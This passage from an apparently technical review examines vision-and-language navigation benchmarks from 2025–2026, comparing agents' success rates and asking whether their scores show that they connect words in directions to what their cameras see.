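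These agents clearly depend on their images. But an agent needs images for more than finding the objects named in the directions. It also uses them to avoid walls, judge how far it has turned and recognise that it has left a room, and blur interferes with all of these. Blur would also hurt an agent that has memorised what one staircase looks like. Some of the drop in performance may also occur because blurred images differ from those in training.

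Wang and colleagues' own agent, StereoNav, lost 8.2% of its performance under motion blur, compared with 38.1% for StreamVLN. StereoNav has two cameras, which help it judge depth. It also receives the approximate or exact location of the goal, marked on its images by a red point, or by a cue at the edge when the goal is out of view. In a smaller test with one camera, this hint alone raised success from 34.4% to 52.3%. An agent that knows where the goal is has less need to recognise blurred rooms, so the hint could explain part of StereoNav's robustness. It also makes StereoNav's 81.1% success rate on R2R-CE hard to compare with the scores of agents that are given directions but not the goal's location.

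An agent can also recognise an object and still fail to act on it. Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *VLN-MME*, used general-purpose models as agents without training them on navigation. They analysed 131 errors of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in 106 of them the agent kept going in circles. In its written reasoning, the model often correctly identified a staircase or the chair it was looking for, but it then walked past the stairs or came close to the chair without stopping.

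Zhao and colleagues took 25 episodes that all their open models had failed and let the agent query another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for help when it was in trouble. The agent then succeeded in 52% of them. They conclude that it had lacked planning more than perception. Because they selected only failed episodes, a second attempt without help might also have succeeded in a few, but probably not in 52%. Qwen3-VL-4B can also process images, so some of its help may have been perceptual.

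Whether an agent succeeds or fails in an episode is therefore weak evidence of whether it has grounded a word. A more direct test is to change what the word refers to and check whether the agent goes somewhere else. Researchers tested robot-arm models this way by swapping instructions between tasks in the same scene.

### What the scores of 2026 establish

The two best general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 82% to 83% of 100 R2R-CE episodes, while one human tester with the same camera view and controls succeeded in 94%. With a sample this small, the 11-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, and another person might have scored differently. On 100 episodes of a continuous version of Room-Across-Room, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 89% and the tester in 83%.

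Agents trained specifically for navigation score nearly as high. Zhou and colleagues list success rates of 77.4% for Robostral Navigate and 72.1% for Qwen-RobotNav on the full unseen validation split of R2R-CE. They also let Claude Opus 5.5 choose between small steps and proposed stopping points, which raised its success rate to 85.7%. Tools that estimated its position and built a map raised the best result to 88%.

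The models with the basic interface had no list of exits, no depth measurements and no map, so the camera was their only source of information about the building. A success rate above 80% would be impossible without using images extensively. This rules out the route-structure shortcut of 2019 for these agents. It does not show how often they needed a particular landmark, because a model that can see where the hallways lead may follow many directions using only the turns they mention.

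Hiding the camera images in this setup would reveal little about grounding, because a model that could not see obstacles would probably score close to zero however well it understood the directions.

Zhou and colleagues could not verify whether the models' training data included these benchmarks. R2R and its buildings have been available to researchers for years, so some of the directions or routes might be in that data. Testing on new directions in newly scanned buildings would avoid this problem.

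### Directions that depend on what the agent sees

Some recent benchmarks try to make success depend on vision. *If, Then, Otherwise* (Lee, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) introduced *CondVLN*, a benchmark whose directions contain a condition. One example tells the agent to go to a stool if there is a coffee table in the kitchen, and otherwise to a light in the bathroom. The text gives both destinations but not which one is correct. If the condition holds half the time and nothing else indicates whether it does, seeing the kitchen provides exactly 1 bit of information that the directions lack.

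Lee and colleagues generated more than 11,500 such directions from lists of the objects in each room and their positions, so they know whether each condition is true. They tested four existing agents on scenes from four collections. Besides ordinary success, they measured conditional success, which also requires the agent to reach every intermediate goal on the correct branch in order. Results for two of the collections, in per cent, were:

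| Agent | AI2-THOR, success | AI2-THOR, conditional success | Matterport3D, success | Matterport3D, conditional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 18.4 | 11.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| NaVILA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Open-Nav | 54.0 | 29.9 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| VLN-Zero | 47.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 9.9 |
| VLN-Zero, correct branch supplied | 46.0 | 29.0 | 16.0 | 5.8 |

For the last row, Lee and colleagues removed the condition and told VLN-Zero only where to go. Its scores should have risen sharply if choosing the branch had been its main difficulty. Conditional success rose by 8 points in AI2-THOR's simulated rooms. In the Matterport3D buildings, both scores fell slightly, so most of VLN-Zero's failures there must come from difficulty finding and reaching the destination.

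The low scores therefore mix poor navigation with wrong decisions. An agent that gets stuck at the start earns no credit for the branch, even if it would have chosen correctly. Agents also had to stop within 1 metre of the goal in these scenes, compared with 3 metres in R2R. Conditional success is not strictly comparable with ordinary success, because it leaves out some failed episodes. In a third collection, Open-Nav scored 33.3% on conditional success and 29.0% on ordinary success.

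Lee and colleagues also did not test an agent without images. Such an agent could always choose the first destination and would be right whenever the condition was true. A clearer measure would count only the episodes in which an agent reaches one of the two destinations, and compare its share of correct choices with that of an agent guessing from the text alone.

### Looking for something that isn't there

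In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent notices that an object is missing. They started from REVERIE, whose instructions name an object in a distant room. For each instruction, a language model wrote a second version naming a plausible object that was not in that room, and a detection program searched every panorama there to confirm its absence. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%.

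The agent has to go to the room, look around and report whether the object is there. Both versions of an instruction have the same starting point and the same room, so an agent that always gives the same answer is right half the time. The unseen validation split contains 718 pairs. The last column below divides correct episodes by those in which the agent reached the room:

| Agent | Reached the room (%) | Reached it and answered correctly (%) | Correct answers once there (%) |
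|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 63 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 66 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 56 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 64 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 66 |

Su and colleagues' system, ROAM, combines a trained agent that finds the room with a language model that directs the search inside it. Once it had reached the room, it still gave the right answer only about two thirds of the time. The large language models in these tests are several generations old, and the stronger models of 2026 might do much better.

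An agent can answer correctly more often than chance without using what it sees. DUET was trained on thousands of these pairs, and the substituted objects might differ from the original ones in ways that the wording reveals. Training an agent on the text alone would measure how much the wording reveals. Su and colleagues also found that DUET saw only 69.5% of the objects in the target room on average, compared with about 82% for ROAM. An agent that reports an object missing without searching the whole room can be right only by luck.

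The main score therefore multiplies correct answers by how much of the room the agent saw and by how closely the length of its search matched a reference. On this measure, DUET scored 4.2% and the better version of ROAM scored 6.1%. The score penalises lucky guesses, but because it combines several requirements, readers cannot tell from a low score which one the agent failed.

### Checking questions with the images removed

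*Lost on Campus* includes the text-only check that the other two benchmarks lack, though only for its questions. The benchmark uses a photorealistic 3D model of a university campus and has 1,000 questions for each of six skills. For example, the model may have to predict what it would see after a series of moves, or find its own position on an overhead map. The share of correct answers for Qwen3.5-27B, in per cent, was:

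| Skill | With images | Text only | Most common answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring its own moves | 82.5 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 16.7 |
| Predicting the next view | 55.3 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 25.0 |
| Judging changes in distance | 61.7 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
| Choosing a step towards a goal | 72.2 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| Finding a position on a map | 43.2 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| Keeping track of an object | 50.0 | 33.0 | 26.0 | 25.0 |

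In the first row, the text-only model scores 44.2%, far above the 16.7% expected from random guessing, but always giving the most common answer would score even higher. The comparison therefore needs more than a random-guess baseline, because the uneven mix of answers makes these questions easier even if their wording reveals nothing about the answer.

On object tracking, the text-only score is 7 points higher than the score from always giving the most common answer, or about three and a half standard errors. Some of these answers therefore seem predictable from the text. Adding images raised the score by at least 17 points on each of the six skills.

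In the main navigation test, the agent receives a photograph of the goal and no directions. On a subset of 150 episodes, Qwen3.5-27B stopped within 5 metres of the goal in 36.7% of them. A program that always chose the move that made its view most similar to the photograph succeeded in 6.7%, and random moves succeeded in 0.7%. The model was evidently doing more than comparing pictures, but a task without directions cannot test whether the model connects words to places.

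A smaller experiment added written directions to 255 harder cases, most of them long routes or intersections. With the photograph alone, the four models had succeeded in 0.4% to 5.9% of these cases. With the directions, success rose by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points for three models and fell by 1.6 points for the fourth. The largest gain was six cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, an overhead map with the goal marked on it raised success by 4.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the directions.
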